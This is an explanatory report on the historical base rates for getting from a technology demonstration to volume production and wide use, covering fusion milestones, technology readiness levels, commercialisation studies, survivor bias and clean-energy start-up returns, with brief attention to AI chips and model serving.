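# How long fusion companies and AI labs take to get from demonstration to mass production: the historical base rates

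## The stages between a demonstration and mass production

After a technology first works, it must go through engineering, fundraising, construction and factory start-up before it can be mass-produced. Researchers have measured how long this took for solar cells, nuclear power stations, light bulbs, batteries and many other products. The same measurement matters for fusion power and artificial intelligence, where a working demonstration can come years before anyone can buy the technology in quantity.

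Past cases should help forecast how long a company will take to go from showing that a device works to making it in large numbers, but different authors measure different periods. One starts counting at a scientific discovery and another at a finished prototype, and they also stop at different points.

People who forecast AI need to know how long these gaps last as much as people who forecast energy do. AI forecasters usually assume that the computing available to train and run models will keep growing. Research can get more out of each chip, but the growth also takes more chips, factories to make them, buildings to house them and power to run them. Each of those has its own prototypes, first units and production lines, so anyone who expects a new chip or a new kind of reactor by a certain year is also forecasting manufacturing.

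### Five milestones

A demonstration is a test or public showing in which a device or system works at least once. It does not establish what the system will cost, how reliable it will be or whether it can be made in quantity. The term covers both laboratory results and engineering prototypes. A laboratory result shows that the principle works under controlled conditions, often in a rig that looks nothing like a product. An engineering prototype is a complete machine that runs in conditions close to those it is meant to work in.

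The first commercial unit is the first plant, chip or product that does paid work for a customer. Engineers also call such a plant "first-of-a-kind". Volume production, or mass production, is the repeated manufacture of near-identical units at a planned rate, quality and cost. A factory reaches it through a ramp, the period in which output rises from the first saleable units to the planned level. Wide use is the last stage, when the technology has reached a stated share of its eventual market, usually well after volume production begins.

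| Milestone | Fusion plant | AI chip | AI model served online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | An experiment releases the intended amount of fusion energy | A new circuit works in simulation or on a small test chip | A trained model does the task in its developer's own tests |
| Engineering prototype | A pilot plant makes electricity, first for hours and then for months | The first complete chips come back from the factory and run real programs | A limited preview handles real requests from selected users |
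| First commercial unit | A plant sells power to a customer | A chip does paid work in a data centre | The first paying customer uses the model |
| Volume production | Suppliers and crews deliver near-identical plants on schedule | The factory ships chips at the planned rate, with the planned share of them working | The service meets demand at the planned speed and cost |
| Wide use | Fusion supplies, say, 1% of a national electricity market | The chip provides a stated share of all AI computing | A stated share of people or firms use the model regularly |

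For chips, tape-out also causes confusion. This is when designers send a finished design to the factory, before any chip exists. At that point, a custom AI chip such as OpenAI's Jalapeño has yet to reach the engineering prototype stage or any later one.

AI models fit the scheme less neatly. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but serving more customers takes more computing power. A developer can go from the first paying customer to a mass service very quickly if enough chips are available. Otherwise, it has to wait for other companies to produce them in volume.

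In fusion, the widest gap may be between the first two rows. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) sets out what a pilot plant would have to do before anyone builds a first commercial plant. It would first produce 100–500 megawatts of heat for at least 100 seconds, then deliver at least 50 megawatts of electricity in runs of about three hours. Next it would operate for about a full year at full power, long enough for heat and neutrons to wear out the internal parts and for crews to replace them, and then repeat that cycle several times. The National Academies argue that utility boards and regulators need evidence on maintenance, component life and construction cost before the first commercial projects start. A company could truthfully announce fusion electricity after the three-hour run, before it had done the year-long test.

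### Technology readiness levels

Engineers and funding agencies often use a finer scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), which NASA developed in the 1970s. According to the International Energy Agency's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario*, the US defence department adopted it for procurement in the early 2000s, and the European Union applied it to research projects in 2014.

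The IEA's *Innovation Gaps* briefly defines each technology readiness level. At level 1, someone has defined the basic principles, and at level 2, an application. At level 3, the concept still needs a prototype. At level 4, an early prototype works in test conditions. At level 5, the components of a large prototype work in the conditions where customers will use them, and at level 6, a full-scale prototype works in those conditions. Level 7 is a pre-commercial demonstration. Level 8 is the first commercial version, full-sized and in its final form, and level 9 is ordinary commercial operation.

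NASA's scale stops at level 9. The IEA adds two levels because a technology that customers can buy may still be far from the scale that energy policy needs. Supply chains or supporting technologies may be missing, and setting them up can force changes in the technology itself. Level 10 is for technologies that are commercial and competitive but need more work to fit into energy systems at scale, and level 11 is for those that have reached predictable growth. The extra levels seem worth adding, since the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) counts around 115 technologies that are commercially available but that hardly anyone has adopted, almost a fifth of all those the agency tracks.

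Of the five milestones, a laboratory result falls at about level 3 or 4 on the scale, an engineering prototype between 5 and 7, a first commercial unit at 8 or 9, and the start of wide use near 11. Volume production has no level of its own, which is the scale's main weakness for questions about factories. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) assigns each technology the highest level at which it has operated successfully anywhere in the world, so one plant is enough to raise a technology's level.

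The levels also give the order of the stages, but not the number of years between them. Some designs stall or drop out, and the same technology can be at different levels in different markets. According to the IEA, the risk that the device will not perform falls at each stage, but overall risk rises because each stage requires more capital.

### Scientific breakeven and net electricity

News coverage tends to confuse two fusion milestones, scientific breakeven and net electricity. A fusion experiment reaches scientific breakeven when the reaction releases at least as much energy as the operators delivered to the fuel. Physicists call the ratio of energy released to energy delivered the scientific gain, Q_sci, so breakeven is Q_sci = 1. Net electricity is much harder to achieve, because the machine has to generate more electricity than all its systems consume.

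The first of these has happened. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US government laser laboratory in California, reached a gain of 1.5 in December 2022. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) records this as the first scientific breakeven in a controlled experiment. In April 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which runs NIF, got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13 (LLNL, 2026).

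How far that is from net electricity follows from a short formula in an earlier paper by Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*:

$$Q_{\text{eng}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}\,\eta_{E}\,(Q_{\text{sci}} + 1) - 1$$

Here η_E is the fraction of the input electricity that becomes heating energy (for NIF, laser light), and η_elec is the fraction of the output heat that a turbine turns back into electricity, typically about 0.4. The "+ 1" is there because the heating energy also comes out again as heat. Q_eng is the electricity left over for the grid, divided by the electricity fed back into the machine. Above zero, the plant has net electricity. (The National Academies divide total output by consumption instead, which puts the same threshold at 1.)

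NIF's lasers are very inefficient. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) puts their consumption at about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, and Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* puts it at around 400. The record shot produced about 10.7 megajoules of heat (8.6 + 2.08). NIF has no turbine, but if it had one, that heat would have generated about 4.3 megajoules of electricity, between 1% and 1.5% of what the lasers drew.

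More efficient lasers would greatly reduce the gain needed. With η_E at 10%, the value Wurzel and Hsu expect for laser fusion, net electricity begins at a gain of 24, and they put the gain for a practical plant at about 100. Magnetic confinement machines waste less energy on heating. At their typical efficiency of 70%, net electricity begins at a gain of about 2.6, though a practical plant probably needs 20 or more.

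Scientific breakeven is not strictly required for net electricity. If a machine recovered 95% of its output as electricity and returned 90% of that to the fuel, the formula gives a surplus at a gain of only 0.5. Few designs could come near these efficiencies, although some companies, including Helion, plan to recover energy directly as electricity, without a steam turbine.

The IEA's 2026 review of the field reports that US researchers have recorded net energy output with lasers, and a page later that no facility has produced more heat than the energy put into it. The choice of boundary also explains this seeming contradiction. In the first statement, the energy input is only the light that reaches the target, while the second makes sense if the input is everything the machine draws. The review also says that nobody has yet connected any of the experiments to a generator.

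Both milestones are ratios of one amount of energy to another, and neither takes into account price, number of machines or hours of operation. A device that cost billions and produced one surplus megawatt for a minute would have achieved net electricity. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain as one of three equally important axes of progress, alongside economics and social acceptance. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen approaches with lower demonstrated performance in the hope that the other two will prove easier. Ranking companies by energy gain is therefore a poor way to predict which will build plants first.

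NIF's record shot repeated a target design that had earlier yielded only 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the improvement to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery. NIF fires about once a day, but the laboratory's *Inertial Fusion Energy* says a laser power plant would use about 600 targets a minute, or 864,000 a day. One excellent target can settle a question in physics, but it doesn't show whether a factory could make nearly a million good enough targets a day at a price the electricity would cover.

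### How one project gets several durations

Suppose that an invented company develops a new battery for power grids, with the following history.

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Laboratory result: a single cell works on a bench |
| 2026 | Engineering prototype: a full-sized battery runs at a test site |
| 2027 | First commercial unit: a utility pays for one and uses it |
| 2030 | Volume production: the factory reaches its planned output |
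| 2035 | Wide use: installations reach 20% of their eventual peak |

The company's sales staff can count one year, from prototype to first customer. An investor interested in the factory counts four, from prototype to volume production, and a historian counts 15, from the laboratory bench to wide use. All three are correct because they measure between different milestones. The five milestones in this example form ten pairs of start and end points, and each pair gives a different number of years.

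Published studies define these stages differently. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues found no agreed quantitative definition of invention, market introduction or widespread commercialisation. The end points they collected from other researchers include 1% of the world's primary energy supply, 10% of a technology's eventual market and 25% of global energy supply. They chose 20% of the peak number of units in use, or of peak installed capacity for power stations, and acknowledge that there is no right answer.

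The peak isn't yet known for a technology that is still growing, so Gross and colleagues use the latest available figure instead. If a technology has 100 units in use today, they date wide use from the year it passed 20. If it later peaks at 500, the threshold becomes 100, and the start of wide use moves to today. Their method therefore tends to understate how long young, growing technologies take to reach wide use.

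The start date can matter even more. Scientists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories made its silicon solar cell in 1954, and in 1955 it built an outdoor module to power telephone lines in Georgia. Solar power therefore took one year to go from the laboratory to useful work if the count starts with the silicon cell, but more than 75 years if it starts with the photovoltaic effect.

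### Base rates and missing cases

Once forecasters have fixed the start and the end, they can look for a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. In the IEA's 2026 count, for example, only 20% of the energy technologies at TRL 9 in 2020 had moved any further since.

The set of cases behind such a figure is its reference class, here energy technologies already on sale in 2020. Among the almost 400 designs and components that the IEA followed from earlier stages of development, around 40% moved up at least one step over the same years, twice the rate for those already on the market. A forecaster who applied the 40% rate to a product already on sale would overestimate its chance of moving up.

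Survivor bias is the error of measuring only the cases that succeeded and treating them as typical of everything that started. Gross and colleagues studied 13 technologies that all reached wide use, and deliberately left out failures, partly because good data on successes were easier to find. Their durations apply only to technologies that worked, so a forecaster looking at a fusion start-up also has to estimate how likely it is to work at all.

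The last difficulty is censored cases, which are still unfinished when the data end, so only their minimum duration is known. Almost 80 of the technologies that the IEA lists as available but not adopted had reached TRL 9 more than five years earlier, and some may never be adopted. If an analyst drops them because they have no adoption date, only technologies that found buyers remain in the sample, and the average wait comes out too short.

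## Histories of technologies that reached wide use

Researchers who study how long commercialisation takes usually pick technologies that are now common and measure the time from each one's invention to its first sale. Published durations range from 4 to 168 years, though much of that spread comes from differences in when researchers start and stop counting. In the study with the most consistent dates, most technologies took one to three decades to get from invention to market, and then typically about two more decades to reach wide use.

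### From invention to wide use

In that study, Gross and colleagues searched two databases for research on how innovations spread, followed up the citations, and kept 13 technologies with enough dated evidence to cover the whole path. They looked for three dates for each technology: invention, market introduction and wide use. Invention usually means the first laboratory test of a prototype. Market introduction is the year when customers could first buy the product or, for power stations, when the first commercial units supplied the grid. Wide use starts at 20% of the peak. The invention date can come from anywhere in the world, but the other two usually come from a single country that adopted the technology early.

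| Technology | Market | Invention | Market introduction | 20% of peak | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television | World | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machine | UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED light | UK | 1992 | 2002 | Not reached by 2016 | 24 or more |
| Video cassette recorder | UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Lithium-ion battery (consumer devices) | World | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
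| Mobile phone | US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power | France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power | Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television | US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power (grid-connected) | Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
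| Car | US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The median total is 32 years. The four electricity generation technologies took longer, with a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Gross and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that power stations last for decades, so they are seldom due for replacement, and that engineers need time to scale up large units.

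The median time from invention to market is 18 years, and the median time from market to wide use is also 18 years. The median for the whole period is 32 years, which is less than the sum of the two medians because a different technology can be in the middle of each list. Nuclear power is the middle case for the time from invention to market, at 18 years. The middle case for the whole period is the compact fluorescent bulb, which took only 5 years to reach the market and 27 more to reach wide use.

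Averages do add up. They come to about 17 years before market introduction and 19 after it, so a technology that had just found its first customers was, on average, a little less than halfway to wide use. (For this split, Gross and colleagues start the gas turbine's market phase in 1975, when a European restriction on gas-fired power stations began, and not in 1990.)

LED lights made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, so their 24 years should not have counted in the median as a completed rise to wide use. Without them, the median for the other 12 technologies is 35.5 years. It is better to keep LEDs as a censored case, meaning that they took at least 24 years. The median for all 13 is then between 32 and 39 years, depending on how long LEDs eventually took to reach wide use.

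### What happened between the dates

A device may already work, and even be on sale, for much of the gap between its invention and its market introduction. Solar power is the clearest example. The table dates its market introduction to 1991, when Germany began its 1,000 Roofs programme. The programme gave grants for 70% of the cost and led to about 2,100 installations on private homes. Companies had been selling solar cells for decades by then. According to the IEA, the cells powered satellites first, then watches and pocket calculators, and later lighthouses, electric fences and holiday homes far from the grid. Those customers would pay a high price for a small amount of power in places that were hard to supply. So the 37 years that the table shows before market introduction include a good deal of commercial manufacturing for off-grid uses.

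Lithium-ion batteries also have two timelines, depending on which market is counted. Researchers developed the lithium cobalt oxide electrode in 1979, and Sony sold the first commercial battery 12 years later, in 1991. The IEA gives about 30 years from first prototype to commercialisation because it counts to batteries that power electric cars. Cars became the main market only in 2015, after video cameras, phones and laptops. The 12-year figure is a better guide to when a new device will first earn money, and the 30-year figure to when it will reach the market that makes it important for energy.

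Johannes Juul finished a 200-kilowatt wind turbine at Gedser, Denmark, in 1957, with the three-bladed layout that later became standard. The oil crises of the 1970s gave manufacturers a reason to return to the design, and in 1975 NASA refurbished Juul's turbine to take measurements from it. The first commercial Danish turbine came in 1979, 22 years after Juul's, and was smaller, producing 30 kilowatts.

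The gas turbine's 46 years mostly reflect Britain's late adoption. General Electric installed an early combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine and a steam turbine together, in the United States in 1949. Mitsubishi and Brown Boveri sold the first large ones in 1970, to Japan and France. British companies ordered none until about 1990, partly because of the European restriction on gas. Britain then reached 20% of the eventual peak in five years, one of the unusually fast national changeovers.

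The 1941 start date for nuclear power is the year a British wartime committee proposed using uranium as a source of power, before any reactor existed. France's first commercial reactors ran 18 years later, in 1959. The IEA also gives 18 years for France but describes it as the time since the "initial prototype", which would mean it counts the committee's proposal as a prototype. This matters when using nuclear power as a precedent for fusion, because fusion researchers already have decades of working experiments behind them.

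### Why an earlier version reported 39 years

Some accounts of this research give an average of 39 years instead of a median of 32. The average of 39 comes from a 2015 working paper, which UKERC's *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies* describes as a draft of the later article. Gopalakrishnan (2017), a business adviser, repeated it in a newspaper column, along with averages of 29 years for products that replaced existing ones and 42 for those aimed at new markets.

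Most of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median. The 13 totals in the published article average 36.5 years, and cars and solar power raise that average.

The researchers also changed their sample and their definitions. *Innovation in energy*, Gross's slides on the earlier review, lists 14 innovations and a separate end point for each category. A new way of generating electricity had to supply 20% of a country's electricity, which is much harder than reaching 20% of the technology's own peak capacity. A replacement product had to overtake the one it was replacing. Under those definitions, the electricity technologies averaged 50 years, compared with 45 in the published version. The category averages on the slides imply about 37 years for all 14 innovations, so about two years of the 39 remain unexplained.

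### From first regular sales to take-off

Other researchers have focused on the formative phase, the early period of experiments and small markets before a technology is scaled up. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured how long this phase lasted for 16 technologies, from early eighteenth-century steam engines to mobile phones and electric bicycles.

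This phase has no obvious start or end date, so Bento and Wilson tried several. The phase could start with the first significant prototype, the first use outside a laboratory, or the first sale that led to a continuing series of products. It could end when the technology reached 10% of its eventual total sales or capacity, when its units reached 10% of their eventual maximum size, when the number of manufacturers peaked or fell sharply, when costs fell fastest, or when 2.5% of potential users had adopted it. Their main estimate runs from the first sale that led to a continuing series to 2.5% adoption. The 2.5% threshold comes from Everett Rogers, a theorist of how innovations spread, who called the first 2.5% of adopters "innovators".

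Measured this way, the formative phase lasted 22 years on average. Stationary steam engines took 85 years, and without them the average falls to about 18. Nuclear power took 13 years, mobile phones 14, wind power 15 and cars 23.

The choice of start and end dates matters more than any of these differences. If Bento and Wilson take the earliest possible start and the latest possible end for each technology, the average rises from 22 years to 75. The figure for wind power rises from 15 years to 115, because the longer count begins with an experimental turbine in 1887 and ends with the steepest fall in costs in 2002.

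Two studies each give a 23-year period for the car, but they measure different stages. Bento and Wilson's period covers early sales, from 1888, when manufacturers began selling cars in series, to 1911. Gross and colleagues' period covers development before the market. It starts in 1885 and ends in 1908 because they date market introduction from the Ford Model T.

*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) covers consumer and industrial products launched in the United States over 150 years. Bento and Wilson report that 30 products in the study took an average of 30 years to go from invention to commercialisation, and another 14 years for sales to take off. The 30-year average is well above the 17-year average for Gross and colleagues' cases. The two samples contain different products, and dating an invention from an early idea or patent gives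 a longer wait than dating it from a working prototype.

### From prototype to 1% of a market

The IEA's 2020 analysis measures the time from first prototype to commercialisation, which is closer to what energy planners need. It finds that successful clean technologies took 10 to 30 years, with LED lighting at the short end and solar power at the long end. Some industrial processes took much longer. Direct reduction, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took around 60 years to go from prototypes in Sweden to the first commercial-scale plant of its type, in South Carolina.

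The IEA then counts the years from market introduction until the technology reached 1% of a national market. Solar power took about 25 years, reaching 1% of the electricity supply first in Spain and soon afterwards in Germany. Electric cars with lithium-ion batteries took 6 years to reach 1% of the car market in Norway, although Norwegians had already spent nearly two decades promoting electric cars with other batteries. In the United States, electric cars took 12 years.

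Countries that adopt a technology later can move faster. The Philippines took about 10 years to go from its first solar power to meeting 1% of demand with it, half as long as Germany took. But Bento, Wilson and Anadon (2018) found in *Time to get ready* that formative phases were also long in the countries that followed the initial markets, and that only the latest adopters showed signs of moving faster.

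The IEA states that new energy technologies take between 20 and almost 70 years to go from first prototype to 1% of a national market, and cites Gross and colleagues among its sources. This figure needs correcting because Gross and colleagues' range of 20 to 69 years is for reaching 20% of peak use, which is usually a much later milestone.

The IEA has also projected how long immature technologies, such as long-haul electric trucks and carbon capture in heavy industry, will take to get from prototype to 1% of the first country's market. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* gives the range as 18 to more than 100 years. The projections assume strong government support and no shortage of money, and they are not evidence of how long past technologies took.

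### The durations side by side

| Study | Cases | From | To | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | Invention | Market introduction | Median 18, range 5–37 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | Market introduction | 20% of peak use | Median 18, range 8–46 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | Invention | 20% of peak use | Median 32, range 20–69 |
| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 | Invention | Commercialisation | Average 30 |
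| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 | Commercialisation | Sales take-off | Average 14 |
| Bento and Wilson | 16 | First continuing series | 2.5% of potential users | Average 22, range 4–85 |
| IEA | Selected successes | First prototype | Commercialisation | 10–30 |
| IEA | Solar power | Market introduction | 1% of a national market | 25 |
| IEA | Electric cars with lithium-ion batteries | Market introduction | 1% of a national market | 6 |

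None of these rows ends at volume production. Bento and Wilson considered dating the point at which manufacturers scaled up production, but dropped the idea because data existed for too few technologies. These studies can only set limits on when volume production began. It normally starts after the first sale and before wide use, so in Gross and colleagues' sample it came, on average, between 17 and 36 years after invention.

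That is a wide interval, and it starts too early for most forecasts about companies. Gross and colleagues and the IEA usually count from the first prototype, which may have been a single cell on a bench, but a company already running a full-sized machine is partway through the interval.

### Direct substitutes

A technology spreads faster when it fits into equipment and habits people already have, according to most of this research. In Gross and colleagues' sample, consumer products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years to go from invention to wide use, compared with 35.5 years for products that created a new market. But the new-market group has only four products, and two of them, cash machines and video recorders, took less than 30 years.

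Bento and Wilson divided their technologies similarly. They counted wind turbines as ready substitutes because they could feed an existing electricity grid, but not steam engines, which required mines and factories to reorganise around them. The formative phase averaged 17 years for the five ready substitutes and 31 years for the six least ready.

This apparently large effect is not robust. The categories were assigned by judgement, and the difference passes only a statistical test loose enough to give a false positive about one time in five. It also depends heavily on the steam engine. Without those 85 years, the average for the least ready group falls from 31 years to about 20, leaving a gap of only three years.

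The 2018 study by Bento, Wilson and Anadon is a better test because it considers several causes at once. It uses a hazard model, a method that estimates the chance of something happening in a given year if it has not happened yet:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{X_{it}\beta}$$

Here h_i(t) is the chance that technology i leaves its formative phase in year t. The term h_0(t) depends only on elapsed time. X_it contains the technology's characteristics in that year, such as its price and whether it is a substitute, and β measures how much each one affects that chance. If e^β for some characteristic is 2, having it doubles the chance in any given year.

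Bento and colleagues found that being a substitute for an existing technology did more to end the formative phase than price or installed capacity did. Their 15 technologies appear to be mostly the same ones as in the earlier study, so their work strengthens the analysis but adds little new evidence.

Fusion has an advantage under this classification because a fusion plant would sell ordinary electricity to an existing grid. Bento and Wilson suggest that large low-carbon power stations are better candidates for a fast formative phase than carbon capture, which needs new pipelines. But they measure that phase from when a manufacturer is already selling units in series. Being a substitute may help a fusion company win later customers, but it does not help the company get its first plant working.

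Agarwal and Bayus also give price a small role. They argue that sales of a new product start low because the first versions are primitive, and take off when competing firms enter the market and improve the product. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, Agarwal calls price unimportant in causing take-off. But firms also enter a market because they expect it to grow, so an increase in competitors may be partly a sign of the coming take-off rather than its cause. Either way, the increase could help forecasters predict take-off.

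### Does unit size matter?

There is less agreement about size. The IEA argues that small units speed up innovation because engineers can build and test them quickly before anyone pays for a factory. Demand can then support many competing factories, which release a new generation of the product every few years. Modular equipment has a similar advantage even when each module is fairly large, because a buyer can add capacity in steps and risk less money on each step.

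Solar panels have become 24% cheaper with each doubling of total capacity since the 1970s, and lithium-ion batteries about 20% cheaper. But the cost of French nuclear power rose for a time as the country built more reactors, partly because it was hard to standardise the supply chain from one project to the next.

Bento and Wilson found that small technologies did not have shorter formative phases than large ones, contrary to their expectation. The phases averaged 24 years for small units and 22 for large ones.

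The published comparison puts the dividing line at one megawatt, with only four technologies below it. That cannot be right, because the sample includes bicycles, electric bicycles, motorcycles, cars, washing machines, mobile phones and light bulbs, all far below a megawatt. A line nearer one kilowatt would fit better, but it would put cars in the same group as nuclear power stations.

The result holds under a more sensible grouping. Those seven consumer products average about 22 years, as do the other nine technologies. But the average for the other nine depends heavily on a few unusual cases. Steam engines raise it, while nuclear power (13 years), jet aircraft (7 years) and fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process (4 years), lower it. Bento and Wilson link these three to the Second World War, when military customers wanted results quickly and cared little about price. The refining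 process also had no data for either of the preferred dates, so its 4 years come from other indicators. Too few ordinary large technologies remain to rule out an effect of size.

The two sides also measure different things. The IEA's evidence is mainly about how quickly costs fall once production is under way, while Bento and Wilson measure how long a technology takes to reach its first 2.5% of users. Solar power is consistent with both. It is the most modular of the four electricity technologies in Gross and colleagues' sample, and it took the longest to reach wide use, at 55 years. Solar panels were small enough to mass-produce, but manufacturers still needed decades of sales in small markets before the panels were cheap enough for the grid.

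In its models of future technologies, the IEA assumes that small ones reach the market faster than large ones. It allows 12 to 14 years from an early prototype to market for batteries, engines and other small or modular devices. For large plants that engineers must adapt to each site, it allows 6 to 8 years from the first large prototype to a full-scale demonstration, and another 7 to 10 to the first commercial introduction, for a total of 13 to 18. The difference is greater than these totals show, because the count for large plants starts at a large prototype rather than an early one. Most proposed fusion power stations would resemble the large plants, unless someone designs one that can be built whole in a factory.

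### Failures and unfinished growth

Survivor bias affects all these studies, including the one by Gross and colleagues. If half of all comparable technologies never reach wide use, a new one has a one in four chance of doing so within 32 years, the median for those that succeed.

The failures missing from these histories may also hold evidence about speed. Bento and Wilson mention that governments pushed designs before they were ready in the American breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the early 1980s, and in German and Dutch attempts to scale up wind turbines rapidly. Because some of the failures were also attempts to shorten the formative phase, researchers who look only at successes might conclude too readily that wartime urgency shortens it. They can avoid this problem by following a group of technologies forward from an early stage, as the IEA did from 2020 to 2025.

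The 55-year figure for solar power may be too low, because solar capacity was still growing when the data ended. Germany had 39.3 gigawatts in 2015, the last year in Gross and colleagues' data, so they set the threshold for wide use at a fifth of that, 7.9 gigawatts, which the country passed in 2009. If German capacity eventually peaks at 200 gigawatts, the threshold becomes 40 gigawatts, which Germany had not reached by 2015, and the duration rises from 55 years to more than 61.

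The same measure that makes young technologies look too fast can have the opposite effect on old ones, such as the car. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, so the threshold was about 52 million, which they reached in 1954. Few people would deny that cars were already in wide use in the United States before then. The number of vehicles kept rising with population and incomes, and each increase raised the threshold and so delayed the date at which cars counted as widely used.

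Recent technologies also look fast because the slow ones have not yet reached wide use and so are missing from the sample. A technology invented in 1990 that takes 40 years to reach wide use won't be included until 2030, while a fast one from the same year is already there. Recent products in Gross and colleagues' list do seem to have spread faster, but the researchers say they would need a larger sample, distributed more evenly over time, to confirm the trend. Bento and Wilson, whose cases go back three centuries, found no clear sign that formative phases are getting shorter.

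## Technologies and companies followed forward from an early stage

Researchers can avoid the survivor bias in histories of successful technologies by following a whole group of young technologies or companies forward, including those that stall. Suppose ten designs reach the prototype stage in the same year, four go on sale ten years later, and the other six never do. Tracing the four successes back gives only the ten-year delay, while following all ten also gives the chance of reaching the market within ten years, which is 40%. Anyone assessing a new prototype needs the 40% figure, because they can't yet tell whether it will reach the market.

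### Yearly rates from the IEA's guide

The IEA has tracked energy technologies since 2020 in an online guide that now has 640 entries. Over five years, 40% of almost 400 pre-commercial designs moved up at least one technology readiness level (TRL), as did 20% of technologies already at TRL 9.

These steps are broader than single readiness levels. A pre-commercial design moves from validated concept to large prototype, then to demonstration, and then to commercial availability. After that, the next steps are growing sales in key markets and then wide deployment in several regions.

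A five-year share can be turned into a yearly chance by assuming that the chance is the same every year:

$$F(t) = 1 - (1 - p)^t$$

Here p is the chance of moving up in any one year, and F(t) is the share that has moved up after t years. For the pre-commercial designs, F(5) is 0.40, so (1 − p)⁵ is 0.60 and p is 9.7%. The median wait is the time when F(t) reaches 0.50.

| Position in 2020 | Moved up by 2025 | Chance per year | Median wait for one step |
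|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet commercial | 40% | 9.7% | 6.8 years |
| Already at TRL 9 | 20% | 4.4% | 15.5 years |

Both medians are longer than the five years the data cover. The second is three times as long as that period and also rests on few cases. Almost 80 technologies have been stuck at TRL 9 for more than five years. If those are the four-fifths that did not move, the whole group had about 100 members and only about 20 moved. With a sample of that size, the true share that moves within five years could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, which would put the median wait between about 10 and 24 years.

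Even that range is probably too narrow, because the technologies did not advance independently. Lithium-ion batteries made several others practical, including electric vehicles and modern grid equipment. Together these account for almost half of the technologies that entered large-scale deployment over the five years.

Under the constant-chance assumption, a technology moving at the pre-commercial rate has a 40% chance of moving up at least one step in five years and about a 31% chance of moving up exactly one, which leaves 9% for two or more. The IEA reports only 3%. Differences between technologies can't explain the shortfall, because a mix of fast and slow ones would produce more double steps.

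A more likely reason is that each step takes a minimum time. For large plants, the IEA gives around 1,000 hours of operation as an example of what level 7 requires, and around 10,000 hours for level 9. Running for 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months without a stop, in addition to the time needed to build the plant. If every technology's steps had to be at least about two and a half years apart, the expected share would fall from 9% to 3%.

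Some of the gap may have other causes. A design that went from demonstration to commercial availability would have to take its second step at the slower TRL 9 rate, which lowers the expected share for such designs to about 4.5%. The 3% may also be a share of all 640 entries, or about 19 technologies. If all 19 came from the 400 pre-commercial designs, they would make up nearly 5% of that group.

The number of technologies at the start is also uncertain. According to the IEA's *Clean Energy Innovation*, the guide began in 2020 with around 400 technologies at all stages, including those already on sale. But Novotný (2026), in *Energy innovations face a challenge in gaining market traction*, takes the figure of almost 400 to cover only technologies that were not yet commercial in 2020. Both can be right only if IEA analysts added some technologies later and worked out their 2020 levels afterwards.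 The IEA adds early technologies as more details become available, so it may be more likely to add those that are making progress. That would reintroduce some survivor bias and make the 40% too high.

The IEA also reports that it raises the readiness level of about 50 technologies a year, roughly 10% of those in the guide. That rate counts moves of a single level and includes technologies already on sale, so it doesn't confirm the 9.7%. In 2025 the 50 upgrades were just under 8% of the entries.

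### Start-ups from the clean-energy boom

A company's chances are lower than those of the technology it works on, because the IEA raises a technology's entry as soon as one project anywhere succeeds. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) followed clean-energy start-ups that raised their A-round, usually the first large round of venture capital, between 2006 and 2011. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies and hope for an "exit", when another firm buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. They put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups in those years and lost over half of it.

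By the end of 2014, more than 90% of the clean-energy start-ups funded after 2007 had failed to return their A-round investors' money. Larger firms had bought fewer than 4% of the clean-energy start-ups on good terms, compared with 6% of medical ones.

A company can fail its investors without going out of business, and about 90% of the venture-backed companies in the data had neither closed nor reached an exit. Gaddy and colleagues treated a company as worthless if it had gone three years without an exit or new funding, and left out those that had raised money more recently. They chose three years because over 80% of the companies that did exit or raise more money had done so within three years of their last round. But a battery company that spent four years building a pilot factory with money it already had would count as a failure.

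Results differed greatly by type of company:

| What the start-up did | Returned per $1 of A-round money |
|---|---|
| Developed new materials, chemicals or processes | About $0.17 |
| Combined existing hardware in new ways | $0.05 |
| Wrote energy software or made software-based devices | About $3.50 |
| Financed and built projects with proven technology | $0.25 |
| Other, such as recycling and efficiency consulting | $0.20 |

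Companies with new materials often raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. Investors usually want an exit within three to five years of a major funding round. At the yearly rate derived from the IEA's guide, 26% to 40% of pre-commercial technologies would move up at least one step in that time.

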